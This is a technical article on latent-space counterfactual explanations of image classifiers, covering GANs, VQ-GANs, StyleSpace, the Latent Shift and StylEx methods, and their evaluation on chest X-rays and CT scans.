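# Latent-Space Counterfactual Explanations of Image Classifiers with Generative Adversarial Networks

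## What is a latent-space counterfactual?

A latent-space counterfactual is an altered copy of an image that shows what would have changed an image classifier's output. The classifier is a trained model that scores each image for a class, such as "cat" or "abnormal chest X-ray". A second network, the generator, turns lists of numbers into images. To explain the classifier's output for a picture, a program finds the list from which the generator reproduces that picture, changes the numbers until the classifier's score moves, and displays the new picture next to the old one. Researchers have done this with faces, pets, diseased leaves, chest X-rays and photographs of the eye. They are often looking for shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but that the developers did not intend the classifier to use.

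### What a heatmap leaves open

Most visual explanations of classifiers are heatmaps, overlays that mark the pixels or regions said to matter for a prediction. *Abnormality Detection and Localization in Chest X-Rays using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), an early chest X-ray study, includes a typical example. The network was trained to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and the heatmap showed the fifth of the image to which its output was most sensitive. This area lay around the heart, which is somewhat reassuring.

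Standard rules for cardiomegaly compare the size of the heart with the size of the lungs. Because the map marked the heart, the researchers concluded that the shape of the heart and its surroundings was enough and that relative lung size probably mattered less. The map does not support that conclusion, because a network that compared heart width with chest width would also be sensitive at the heart's border, where moving the border changes the ratio. A network that responded to the brightness of the heart or the sharpness of its edge would be sensitive there too.

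*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) describes heatmaps as giving the "where" without the "what". One of the paper's classifiers scored chest X-rays for abnormality. Its score rose when the left side of the heart grew, which a heatmap could have located. The score also rose when the image became darker. Darkening affects every pixel, so an accurate heatmap of it would cover the whole image and be no use to a radiologist. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which introduced the StylEx method, makes the same criticism for size and colour, and adds that a heatmap can show which area to alter but not how to alter it.

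### The counterfactual explanation

Counterfactual explanations grew out of a debate about European data protection law. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) looked for an explanation that a company could give to someone rejected by an automated system without having to teach them how the system works. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000, but would have approved it if the applicant had earned £45,000.

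In general form, a model returned score $p$ because certain variables had values $v_1, v_2, \dots$; had they had values $v_1', v_2', \dots$ and had everything else stayed the same, the score would have been $p'$. An ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, and Wachter and colleagues borrow the philosophers' phrase "closest possible world" for it. To compute one, they keep the model $f$ fixed and search for a new input $x'$:

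$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y'$ is the target score, and $d$ is a measure of distance. The first term pushes the score towards $y'$, and the second keeps $x'$ near $x$. In practice, the method solves for $x'$, raises the weight $\lambda$, and repeats until the score is close enough to $y'$.

The counterfactual depends heavily on the distance $d$. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes to these inputs that would bring each student's prediction to the average. With the ordinary squared distance, and race restricted to its two permitted values, the search returned a grade-point average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. Grade points span a much smaller range than exam scores,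 so even changes that were large for a grade-point average added little to the distance. Rescaling each variable by its spread in the data brought the grades back to possible values.

Counterfactuals describe only the model. Lang and Mosseri (2022) warn in *Introducing StylEx* that their method explains "a classifier, not reality". If a wider heart in an image raises the abnormality score, this shows how the classifier behaves, not what a wide heart means for a patient.

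### Why the nearest image explains nothing

A grade-point average of −1.6 is obviously wrong. When the input is an image, the same failure is hard to see. A colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of more than three million numbers, and a small change $\delta$ to them moves the score by roughly

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \approx \sum_i \delta_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Suppose every $\delta_i$ has the same tiny size $\varepsilon$ and the sign that raises the score. The score then rises by $\varepsilon$ times a sum of three million positive terms. The sum can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is far too small to see, so the nearest image with a different classification usually looks identical to the original. Researchers call such images adversarial examples and study them mainly as a way to attack classifiers.

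Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, showed that both come from the same optimisation problem, which is to find the closest $x'$ that the model assigns to another class. This shared definition doesn't explain why a loan applicant learns something from a counterfactual while a person comparing an X-ray with its adversarial copy, which looks identical, learns nothing.

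Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why adversarial examples do not work as explanations. The usual distance measures in adversarial research favour small changes to many variables, and the resulting images lie slightly outside the space of real ones. Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Other researchers have flipped classifiers by changing a single pixel, and this change explains nothing even though it is plainly visible and as sparse as possible. Adversarial images also keep working after someone prints them and photographs the print with a poor camera, so it is odd to call them impossible. Browne and Swift argue instead that adversarial changes fail to explain because pixel values mean nothing to people, whereas a feature such as income means something to the applicant. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*,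 finds the formal difference in the relation to the true label and in how strictly the changed input must stay close to the original. An adversarial example must be misclassified, while the classifier may well be right about a counterfactual.

Browne and Swift's diagnosis is the useful one for anyone building a tool, because it suggests searching over different variables. *Explaining in Style* aims for a difference that a person can easily put into words, for instance that larger pupils would lower the probability of "cat" by ten per cent. Substituting a photograph of a random dog would lower it too, but would change everything in the picture. The search needs variables in which a small change produces a difference in the image that people can see and name, and generative models can supply something close to that.

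### The networks and the notation

The classifier $f$ gives image $x$ a score $f(x)$ for one class. The last layer of a two-class classifier produces a logit $\ell$, which can be any real number, and the formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ converts it to a probability. Whether the score is the logit or the probability matters when measuring effects. Raising the logit from 0 to 2 takes the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, while raising it from 4 to 6 only takes it from 0.982 to 0.998. Reporting probabilities can therefore hide a substantial change in a confident prediction. *Explaining in Style* uses logits.

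The generator is $G$. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, it learns by competition. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared it to a gang of counterfeiters working against the police. The police are a second network, the discriminator $D$, which outputs the probability that an image is real. The two train on one objective, which $D$ tries to raise and $G$ to lower:

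$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The input $z$ is the latent code, a list of random numbers, and the latent space is the space of all such lists. With unlimited capacity and ideal training, the generator would match the training data exactly and the discriminator could do no better than chance. Real generators fall short of this. The set of images a generator can produce is called its range. Goodfellow and colleagues generated images from codes along a straight line between two others, and the resulting handwritten digits changed gradually from one numeral into another, a smoothness that counterfactual methods rely on.

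A plain GAN maps codes to images but not images to codes, and explaining a real X-ray requires its code. One can search for a code whose generated image matches the X-ray, which is called GAN inversion, or train an encoder $E$ that computes a code directly. An autoencoder trains an encoder and a decoder together so that the output copies the input, $G(E(x)) \approx x$. Here $G$ is the decoder, which maps codes to images as a GAN's generator does.

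The VQ-GAN is an autoencoder trained with a discriminator. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) introduced it in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* to compress images heavily without losing realistic detail. The encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors, typically 16 by 16. The model then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, which usually has 1,024 entries, and the decoder reconstructs the image from those entries. Training penalises perceptual differences between the reconstruction and the original, while the discriminator is trained to distinguish reconstructed patches from real ones. Replacing a vector with its nearest entry has no usable gradient, so Esser and colleagues pass the decoder's gradient back across that step unchanged.

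StyleGAN2, the generator behind StylEx, first passes the random code $z$ through a stack of layers to get an intermediate code $w$ of 512 numbers. Each layer of the generator then applies its own learned linear map (plus a constant) to $w$ to get the settings for that layer's channels. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) named the space of all these settings StyleSpace. For images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, it has 9,088 coordinates, of which 6,048 act on the internal feature maps and 3,040 on the conversion to colour.

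StyleSpace is attractive because its coordinates tend to control one visible feature each. Wu and colleagues sampled half a million codes from a StyleGAN2 trained on faces, automatically labelled the resulting portraits for features such as grey hair, smiling and lipstick, and measured how nearly each number controlled a single feature. On a scale where 1 is perfect, $z$ scored 0.31, $w$ 0.54 and StyleSpace 0.75. Lower scores mean more entanglement, in which one move in latent space changes several visible features together. They found 1,871 coordinates that acted consistently on one region of the face, with separate ones for the visibility of the ear, its shape, and an earring. None of the 3,040 colour coordinates had a local effect; they changed the whole picture. Altering a cue like exposure would need a coordinate with that kind of global effect, though we can't infer from a face generator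 what an X-ray generator will learn.

### Encode, move, decode

With these parts in place, the recipe is short.

1. Encode: compute the code of the real image, $z = E(x)$.
2. Move: change the code to $z'$, for instance by going a distance $\alpha$ along a direction $v$, so that $z' = z + \alpha v$.
3. Decode: produce the counterfactual image $x' = G(z')$ and read off its score $f(x')$.

A direction is a fixed way of changing the latent code, and the visible change it produces, such as a wider heart or a darker exposure, is an attribute. It is fairer to compare the edited image $x'$ with the unedited copy $G(E(x))$ than with the real image $x$, because the copy already differs from $x$ before the code is changed. The difference between $f(x)$ and $f(G(E(x)))$ is the reconstruction gap. When it is large, the copy has lost or altered something that affects the classifier's output.

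*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives the move in its most direct form, repeated small steps up the gradient of the score, $z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z))$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_z f(G(z)) = J_G(z)^{\top}\, \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=G(z)},$$

where $J_G$ records how each pixel responds to each number in the code. The last factor is the pixel gradient, the very thing that makes adversarial examples. Multiplying by $J_G^{\top}$ discards every part of it that the generator cannot produce by adjusting its code, and scattered pixel noise is mostly of that sort. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, who use a single gradient of this type with a simple autoencoder, say they want "the exact opposite of an adversarial attack".

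That protection is partial. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) point out that a powerful generator can itself produce adversarial images that stay within its range and flip the classifier's decision for no reason a viewer could name. The problem with $d$ therefore remains in latent space. They address it by measuring distance using the internal features of vision models hardened against adversarial changes.

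Methods differ in their generator, which may be a plain autoencoder, a VQ-GAN or a StyleGAN, and the choice determines what kinds of changes are possible. They also differ in whether the classifier was involved in training the generator, the distinction *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses to divide the field. A generator trained independently can serve many classifiers, but the usual search through its codes needs a classifier with usable gradients, and those gradients can vanish during the search. Conditioning the generator on the classifier's output avoids this problem but requires training a new generator for each classifier. StylEx takes this approach because, as *Explaining in Style* argues, a GAN trained only on retinal photographs may never reproduce the subtle signs of disease on which a diagnosis depends.

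Methods also differ in how they find the move. Latent Shift follows the gradient. StylEx tries the StyleSpace coordinates one at a time and keeps those that change the score most. Translation GANs don't search, because they learn to map an image directly to a version belonging to another class.

### Two networks behind one picture

Suppose a counterfactual X-ray has a wider heart, a darker exposure and a higher abnormality score than the original. Lang and colleagues' expert panel suspected that exposure varies more on portable X-rays, which hospitals often take of sicker patients. A generator trained on such data could have learned to widen the heart and darken the image together. The counterfactual would then look the same whether the classifier responds to the heart, the exposure, or both. If the classifier relies on a cue that the generator cannot produce, no counterfactual will show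 it, which makes this error even harder to detect.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to using a generator to explain a classifier. They argue that this uses one black box to explain another, and that a change in the picture may come from the classifier, from what the generator has learned about how images look, or from the search. Their method has no generator and instead shifts pixels in a small region towards values taken from images that the classifier already labels as diseased. They also question whether counterfactuals need to look realistic. If a small change that no doctor would recognise as disease flips the prediction, an auditor ought to see it, and a generator that only makes plausible X-rays will tend to hide it.

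A latent-space counterfactual is produced by a generator and a classifier together, but it is meant to explain only the classifier. When an attribute changes in the image, it is therefore hard to tell how much of the change is due to the classifier. Most work has accepted this ambiguity and kept the generator, because without it the counterfactuals would lose the nameable changes that made them worth looking at.

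## How does Latent Shift follow a classifier's gradient?

Latent Shift explains a classifier with an autoencoder and a single gradient. Cohen and colleagues developed it for chest X-rays because they found the existing methods hard to use. GANs take a long time to train and are sensitive to their settings, and some methods train the generator and the classifier together, so they can't explain a classifier that is already trained. The original Latent Shift therefore replaces the GAN with the decoder of an ordinary autoencoder, a convolutional network trained without the classifier to reconstruct X-rays from four public collections. Later versions, starting with *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023), use a VQ-GAN.

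### From one gradient to a short video

For an X-ray $x$, the encode, move and decode recipe becomes:

1. Encode the image, $z = E(x)$, and decode it again to get an unedited copy $G(z)$. The copy usually scores somewhat lower than the original.
2. Run the classifier on the copy and compute the gradient of its score with respect to the code, $\nabla_z f(G(z))$. This happens only once.
3. Move along that gradient by an amount $\lambda$:

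$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda\, \nabla_z f(G(z)), \qquad x'_\lambda = G(z_\lambda).$$

4. Repeat step 3 for a range of $\lambda$, decode each code, and play the images in order as a short video.

Positive values of $\lambda$ should raise the score and negative values lower it. In a video for cardiomegaly, the heart might shrink and grow while the ribs stay still. All the latent codes lie on one straight line, so the video shows one combined change becoming stronger or weaker.

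Using a probability $p$ or a logit $\ell$ as the score makes little difference here, because $\nabla_z p = p(1-p)\,\nabla_z \ell$ and so the two gradients point in the same direction. When the classifier is very confident, $p(1-p)$ is tiny, so a probability score needs a larger $\lambda$.

### What the decoder lets through

The first section gave the latent gradient as the pixel gradient multiplied by $J_G^\top$. To see where this comes from, let $x_i$ be the pixels of the decoded image and $z_j$ the numbers in the code. A small increase in $z_j$ changes pixel $i$ at the rate $\partial G_i/\partial z_j$. Each pixel change then moves the score in proportion to the classifier's sensitivity to that pixel, $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Adding up the effects gives

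$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_j} f(G(z)) = \sum_i \frac{\partial G_i}{\partial z_j}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The rates $\partial G_i/\partial z_j$ make up the decoder's Jacobian $J$, which has one row per pixel and one column per latent number. Column $j$, viewed as an image, shows how each pixel changes as $z_j$ increases. The sum above measures how well this image aligns with the pixel gradient $g$. Computing this sum for every column gives $J^\top g$.

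Decoding the shifted code turns the move back into pixels. For small $\lambda$,

$$x'_\lambda \approx G(z) + \lambda\, J J^\top g, \qquad f(x'_\lambda) \approx f(G(z)) + \lambda\, \lVert J^\top g \rVert^2.$$

The second formula implies that a small enough positive step raises the score, unless $J^\top g$ is zero. The first formula shows why the result isn't an adversarial example. Whatever $g$ contains, the change in the image is a linear combination of the columns of $J$, so it consists only of changes that the decoder can make.

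In one example, an image has three pixels and the decoder has one latent number. Increasing that number brightens the first two pixels equally and doesn't affect the third, so the decoder's Jacobian $J$ is the column $(1, 1, 0)$. If the pixel gradient $g$ is $(2, 1, -50)$, the classifier is much more sensitive to the third pixel than to the others, and an adversarial attack would change mainly that pixel. Latent Shift computes $J^\top g = 2 + 1 + 0 = 3$ and changes the image in the direction $(3, 3, 0)$, so the third pixel doesn't change.

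Discarding the third pixel is helpful if the classifier's sensitivity to it is an accident of training. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* that much of the pixel gradient reflects this kind of accidental sensitivity. Real images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible pixel values, and a classifier trains only on images from that region. Its training does little to determine how it responds to patterns that take an image out of the region, and a pixel-by-pixel search exploits those patterns. But Latent Shift also discards the third pixel if it is a genuine cue that the decoder failed to learn.

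The matrix $JJ^\top$ also rescales the gradient components it keeps. Suppose one latent number controls exposure and another controls heart width, the two pixel patterns don't overlap, and a unit increase in the exposure number changes the pixels three times as much as a unit increase in the heart number. Suppose also that the classifier is equally sensitive to equal amounts of pixel change in either pattern. The latent gradient is then $(3, 1)$, and decoding multiplies the first entry by three again, so the counterfactual contains nine times as much exposure change as heart change. A viewer would conclude that the classifier relies mostly on exposure, even though the ratio comes entirely from the decoder.

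These formulas hold only for small moves. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* that latent gradient steps can reach codes unlike any the decoder was trained on, where it has to extrapolate. They propose measuring distance so that paths through such regions count as longer, and tested the idea on tables of census and credit data. Latent Shift guards against this problem only by limiting $\lambda$.

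### How far to move

The image doesn't visibly change if $\lambda$ is too small, and it degrades if $\lambda$ is too large. Cohen and colleagues choose the ends of the video so that the score drops by 30% at one end and rises by 5% at the other. The range is uneven because they found a disease easiest to recognise when it was disappearing from the image, whereas earlier work had tended to exaggerate it.

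The pseudocode finds the lower end of the $\lambda$ range with a crude search that starts at $\lambda = 0$ and goes down in steps of 10. It stops if the classifier's score starts rising again, if the score has dropped by more than 0.5 (a looser limit than the one in the main text), or if $\lambda$ reaches −1,000. The useful range depends on the decoder, so these numbers don't carry over to a new one.

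The 2023 face version subtracts the gradient and searches until the score has fallen by 0.6 or begins to rise. Crossing the decision boundary at 0.5 didn't always give a reasonable counterfactual. *Adding the Latent Shift attribution method*, a proposed addition to Captum, a library of explanation tools, also stops the search when the pixels have changed too much, to avoid artefacts. A reviewer wondered whether the method belonged with the library's robustness tools, since it generates adversarial inputs. The developer preferred to list it as an explanation method.

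### One step or many

Searching latent space with a classifier's gradient was not new in 2021. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, used a generative model with an encoder and minimised a loss with two parts:

$$\min_z\; \mathcal{L}(x, G(z)) + c\,\ell(f(G(z)), y').$$

The first part penalises differences from the original image, the second is the classifier's training loss for the target class $y'$, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between them. The formula is close to that of Wachter and colleagues, except that the search changes the latent code instead of the input. The search takes a small step, recomputes the gradient at the new latent code, and repeats until the predicted label changes.

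Joshi and colleagues used xGEMs to look for gender bias in classifiers of hair colour. They trained one classifier on all the celebrity photographs of people with black or blond hair, and another on a deliberately biased selection containing only black-haired men and blond women. They generated counterfactuals with the other hair colour and used a separate network to check whether the person's apparent gender had changed too. It changed in 17% of cases for the first classifier and 43% for the second. For blond women, the figures were 5% and 50%.

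The test clearly detected the rigging, but the first classifier's results are harder to interpret. Its counterfactuals changed the gender of 46% of black-haired men. The averages in the paper imply that only about 6% of the blond people in the test were men. If the training photographs were similar, the classifier may have learned to treat a masculine face as evidence against blond hair. A generator trained on such photographs may equally have been poor at producing images of blond men, which would cause the same gender change.

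*Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020) simplified the search by using a plain autoencoder and dropping the penalty for differing from the original. The loss depends only on how far the classifier's score is from a target, normally 0.5. The counterfactual stays near the original because the search starts at the original's code and stops once the score reaches the target.

They compared Latent-CF with gradient descent on the pixels, using a classifier that distinguished handwritten fours from nines. The pixel search altered 97% of the pixels, mostly by small amounts, while Latent-CF altered 30% and left the black border unchanged. Latent-CF took 1.4 seconds per image and the pixel search took 0.3. A method with five loss terms altered only 16% of the pixels but took 7.3 seconds. Replacing the autoencoder with a variational one, whose latent space is more regular, made almost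 no difference.

On loan applications with six variables, Latent-CF and the pixel-style search changed the same share of variables. With so few inputs, a search can't fool the classifier through thousands of tiny changes, so a decoder has far fewer such changes to suppress.

Latent Shift takes one long step where these methods take many short ones. In *ACAT*, Fontanella, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) found cases where that fails. They tried to lower a classifier's probability that brain CT scans from a stroke trial contained a lesion. On two scans that started near 1, the single step never got the probability below 0.51 on one and 0.46 on the other, across a wide range of $\lambda$. Their own method, which takes 20 steps and penalises distance from the original code, brought both below 0.2.

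The single step fails when the gradient at the starting point no longer gives a good direction further along the line. Repeating the step is not enough on its own. When Fontanella and colleagues removed the distance penalty and repeated the steps on one of the scans, some step sizes reached a low probability, but the resulting images looked nothing like the original brain.

They also checked whether the most strongly altered pixel fell in the correct one of six brain regions. It did 58% of the time for Latent Shift, 61% for the plain pixel gradient and 65% for their method, with standard errors of about two percentage points. The comparison may put Latent Shift at a disadvantage, since their autoencoder lacked the bottleneck that lets the decoder filter.

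### How small should the code be?

The bottleneck is the narrowest part of an autoencoder, and its size is the number of values in the code. Cohen and colleagues chose a size of 4,608. Their classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total. Small changes to the code can therefore move a decoded X-ray in at most 4,608 independent directions, about 9% of the 50,176 available to an adversarial attack on the pixels.

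They chose the bottleneck size largely by eye, using videos for cardiomegaly. With a large bottleneck, the changes were spotty. They appeared in the correct part of the chest but didn't obviously make the heart larger or smaller, and the frames didn't flow smoothly. With a smaller bottleneck, the heart itself seemed to change size. With a very small one, the decoder lost details such as the ribs.

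This is consistent with the algebra, since each extra latent number can add a column to $J$ and let through more of the pixel gradient. A decoder that could produce any image would filter out none of it. Choosing the bottleneck's size therefore means choosing between a decoder that reproduces fine cues and one that makes changes a person can name, and a plain autoencoder has few ways to avoid that choice.

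Cohen and colleagues report that larger bottlenecks gave heatmaps that overlapped better with doctors' outlines of the disease, even though the images looked worse. In their appendix, however, they describe "no strong trend" in a comparison on ten cardiomegaly images. They also noticed that the overlap fell late in training while the autoencoder was still getting better at reconstructing X-rays, so a lower reconstruction error does not necessarily mean a better explanation.

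### The overlap test

To compare Latent Shift with ordinary heatmaps, Cohen and colleagues had to flatten the video into a single image. For each pixel $i$, their preferred map records the largest difference between any frame and the unedited copy:

$$M_i = \max_\lambda \left| G(z_\lambda)_i - G(z)_i \right|.$$

They tried three other conversions, including averaging the frames and subtracting the first from the last, and could hardly tell the results apart.

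Any such map, like other heatmaps, is poor at showing cues such as size. Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every circle is twice as large as every square, so a classifier can go by size and ignore shape. Counterfactuals would show bigger squares and smaller circles, while a heatmap would just highlight the squares and circles.

The test used 80 images for each of six findings, in which doctors had outlined or boxed the disease. Cohen and colleagues kept as many of the map's strongest pixels as the doctors' region contained. They computed the intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the two regions divided by the total area they cover. Because the regions are the same size, an IoU of $u$ means that a fraction $2u/(1+u)$ of the highlighted pixels lies inside the doctors' region. This fraction is about half for an IoU of 0.33 and about 6% for an IoU of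 0.03.

The experiments used three classifiers. XRV-all was trained on seven X-ray datasets and XRV-mimic on one. The third came from the company JF Healthcare and had once ranked first in a public competition. Each cell below gives the mean IoU for Latent Shift, the mean IoU for the plain pixel gradient, and the classifier's AUC, in that order. The AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random image with the disease above a random image without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

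| Finding | XRV-all | XRV-mimic | JF Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.11 / 0.07 / AUC 0.78 | 0.08 / 0.06 / AUC 0.70 | 0.09 / 0.13 / AUC 0.77 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.33 / 0.35 / AUC 0.90 | 0.21 / 0.25 / AUC 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.45 / AUC 0.90 |
| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.16 / 0.12 / AUC 0.87 | 0.11 / 0.08 / AUC 0.80 | 0.16 / 0.18 / AUC 0.87 |
| Mass | 0.14 / 0.16 / AUC 0.82 | not predicted | not predicted |
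| Lung opacity | 0.20 / 0.21 / AUC 0.84 | 0.15 / 0.13 / AUC 0.75 | not predicted |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.02 / 0.01 / AUC 0.78 | 0.03 / 0.01 / AUC 0.67 | not predicted |

Latent Shift and the plain gradient each had the higher overlap in seven of the fourteen combinations. Overlap also varied a great deal between images. For atelectasis with XRV-all, the mean was 0.11 and the standard deviation was 0.12. Cardiomegaly had the highest overlap, at 0.21 to 0.35 for Latent Shift and 0.25 to 0.45 for the gradient. This is probably partly because a box around the heart is large, so even randomly chosen pixels would often land in it.

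The pneumothorax results are puzzling because both classifiers detected the condition better than chance, with AUCs of 0.78 and 0.67, yet hardly any of the highlighted pixels fell inside the doctors' outlines. The other heatmap methods also scored no higher than 0.03.

The classifiers may have been using a shortcut. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube into the chest, and one radiologist who reviewed the explanations was sure that the tube alone sometimes triggered the prediction. A classifier that had learned to detect tubes could have a respectable AUC and almost no overlap. The classifiers might also have been responding to another disease that often accompanies a pneumothorax.

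The outlines are also open to question. Some may be wrong, and even a correct one marks where the disease is, which may not be where the image changes as the disease gets worse. For a classifier that compares heart width with chest width, a perfect counterfactual would move the edges of the heart and leave its middle unchanged. Much of the doctors' box would then be empty on the map, so the overlap would be mediocre even though the counterfactual was perfect. One of the radiologists remarked that many explanations marked the boundary of an abnormality rather than the abnormality itself.

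The error could also come from Latent Shift itself. The visible sign of a pneumothorax is often a fine line at the edge of the lung, which is easily lost at 224 by 224 pixels. If the decoder can't reproduce that line, $J^\top g$ contains no trace of it, and the strongest pixels on the map will be elsewhere. A classifier that used the line correctly would then appear not to use it.

Each of these faults leads to the same low score, so Cohen and colleagues write that they "cannot conclude which one is in error". On their conference poster, they call the scores inconsistent with how much better the method looks. I would give the scores little weight as evidence for or against the method, since the bottleneck experiments suggest that overlap can improve while the counterfactuals get worse.

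Comparing two classifiers through the same autoencoder is more informative. For one cardiomegaly image, the map for JF Healthcare's classifier mostly marked the right side of the heart, while the map for XRV-all marked both sides. Both maps used the same image and decoder, so the difference must come from the classifiers. This doesn't prove that either map is complete, because both can show only changes that the decoder can produce.

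### From X-rays to CT scans

A CT scan is a stack of cross-sectional images, and a classifier may need the whole stack to make a prediction. In *Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2025) extended Latent Shift to such classifiers. They trained their autoencoder, a VQ-GAN, on single slices because one for whole scans would need far more memory and there are few scans to train it on. Training used 1,447,551 slices from 12,686 scans and took 33 days on one graphics processor. They preferred a VQ-GAN to a diffusion model, which generates an image over many iterations, so its latent space isn't easy to use in a method that computes one gradient.

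To explain a prediction, the program encodes and decodes each slice separately, stacks the decoded slices into a volume, and gives the whole volume to the classifier. Tracking gradients for all the slices at once would exhaust the processor's memory, so the program computes them for only about ten neighbouring slices at a time, and only those slices can change. The search lowers $\lambda$ until the score stops falling, or stops early if the pixels change by more than 5% in total. Each group of slices takes about 30 seconds, so a scan of 100 slices takes five minutes.

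Cohen and colleagues first explained a model whose correct explanation they already knew. The model marks which pixels of a scan belong to the lungs, so the sum of its output measures lung size. Lowering that sum should shrink the lungs, and in the counterfactuals it did, but only up to a point. They think the VQ-GAN probably could not represent smaller lungs.

The second was a classifier for pleural effusion, fluid between the membranes around the lungs. In the scan examined most closely, the counterfactual reduced the bright areas of fluid along the edge of the lung. Analyzing the scan five slices at a time also showed which parts of the body affected the classifier's score. Changes to slices 30 to 35 lowered the score most, and changes to slices 45 to 50 and 55 to 60 also lowered it.

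Across 77 scans with an effusion, the average score fell from 0.24 to 0.15. Scans without an effusion averaged 0.05, so the counterfactuals closed a little under half of the gap. The effect is modest, especially since each scan's result comes from the group of slices that lowered the score most. Larger groups lowered the score further but gave a less precise location. The method itself causes part of the remaining gap, because fluid often extends over more than a dozen slices and the program can remove it from only one group at a time.

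Cohen and colleagues also compared heatmaps on one slice with a clear effusion. Latent Shift and the plain pixel gradient marked the fluid, but two other common methods, Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM, did not. As they acknowledge, this is a failure only if the classifier was using the fluid.

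## How does StylEx build a generator around one classifier?

StylEx trains a StyleGAN2 with the classifier inside the training loop, so the generator has to learn details that affect the classifier's score. Latent Shift, by contrast, can show only the changes that its autoencoder happened to learn. StylEx then searches StyleSpace for single coordinates that each change the score, whereas Latent Shift blends all its changes into one video. For a cat-and-dog classifier, the search yields separate edits to the ears, pupils and mouth, where older GAN methods produced one morph from cat to dog.

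### The training loop

In *Explaining in Style*, three networks train at the same time: an encoder $E$, a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$. The classifier already exists and doesn't change. Write $\ell(x)$ for its logits on image $x$, one per class, and $p(x)$ for the probabilities they give. A training step goes like this:

1. The encoder turns a training image $x$ into a code $w = E(x)$ of 512 numbers, which replaces StyleGAN2's random one.
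2. The program appends the classifier's logits to $w$. With two classes, the code now has 514 numbers.
3. The generator's layers compute their StyleSpace coordinates from this longer code.
4. The generator draws a copy of the image, $x' = G(E(x), \ell(x))$.
5. The discriminator, the encoder and the classifier all process the copy, and the training losses compare their outputs with those for the original.

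Step 3 ties StyleSpace to the classifier. The coordinates of a layer are

$$s = A\,w + B\,\ell(x) + b,$$

where $A$, $B$ and $b$ are learned. A coordinate with large entries in $B$ moves up and down with the classifier's output. Later edits change $s$ directly, after this step, so changing one coordinate leaves the others where they were.

### The losses

The total loss has four parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \mathcal{L}_{cls}.$$

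The adversarial loss keeps the copies realistic. The discriminator has the usual GAN objective, and the generator minimises $\mathcal{L}_{adv} = -\log D(x')$.

The path regularisation comes from StyleGAN2:

$$\mathcal{L}_{reg} = \mathbb{E}_{w,y}\left(\lVert J_w^{\top} y \rVert_2 - a\right)^2.$$

Here $J_w$ is the generator's Jacobian, $y$ is an image of random noise, and $a$ is a running average of the length $\lVert J_w^{\top} y \rVert_2$. Latent Shift computes the same product $J_w^\top y$, but with the classifier's gradient in place of the noise. The penalty encourages steps of equal size in $w$ to change the image by equal amounts in any direction. This works against the scaling imbalance that can distort Latent Shift's counterfactuals, but the penalty applies to $w$, not to individual StyleSpace coordinates.

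The reconstruction loss makes the copy resemble the original in three ways:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \lVert x' - x \rVert_1 + \mathrm{LPIPS}(x', x) + \lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert_1.$$

The first term adds up the pixel differences. The second, LPIPS, compares the two images inside a separate image-recognition network, which agrees better with human judgements of similarity than pixel differences do:

$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(x', x) = \sum_l \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_i \lVert \omega_l \odot (\phi_l(x')_i - \phi_l(x)_i) \rVert_2^2.$$

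Here, $\phi_l(x)_i$ is the network's normalised response at position $i$ of layer $l$, $N_l$ is the number of positions, and $\omega_l$ holds the learned channel weights. The third term of the reconstruction loss keeps the copy's code close to the original's.

The published formula adds the three terms without weights, but the developers weighted the pixel term by 1 and the other two by 0.1. These weights appear in work by van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style*, who tried to rebuild the system and asked one of its developers for details.

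The last part is the classifier loss, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the classifier's probabilities for the copy and for the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} = D_{KL}[\,p(x') \,\|\, p(x)\,] = \sum_y p_y(x') \log \frac{p_y(x')}{p_y(x)}.$$

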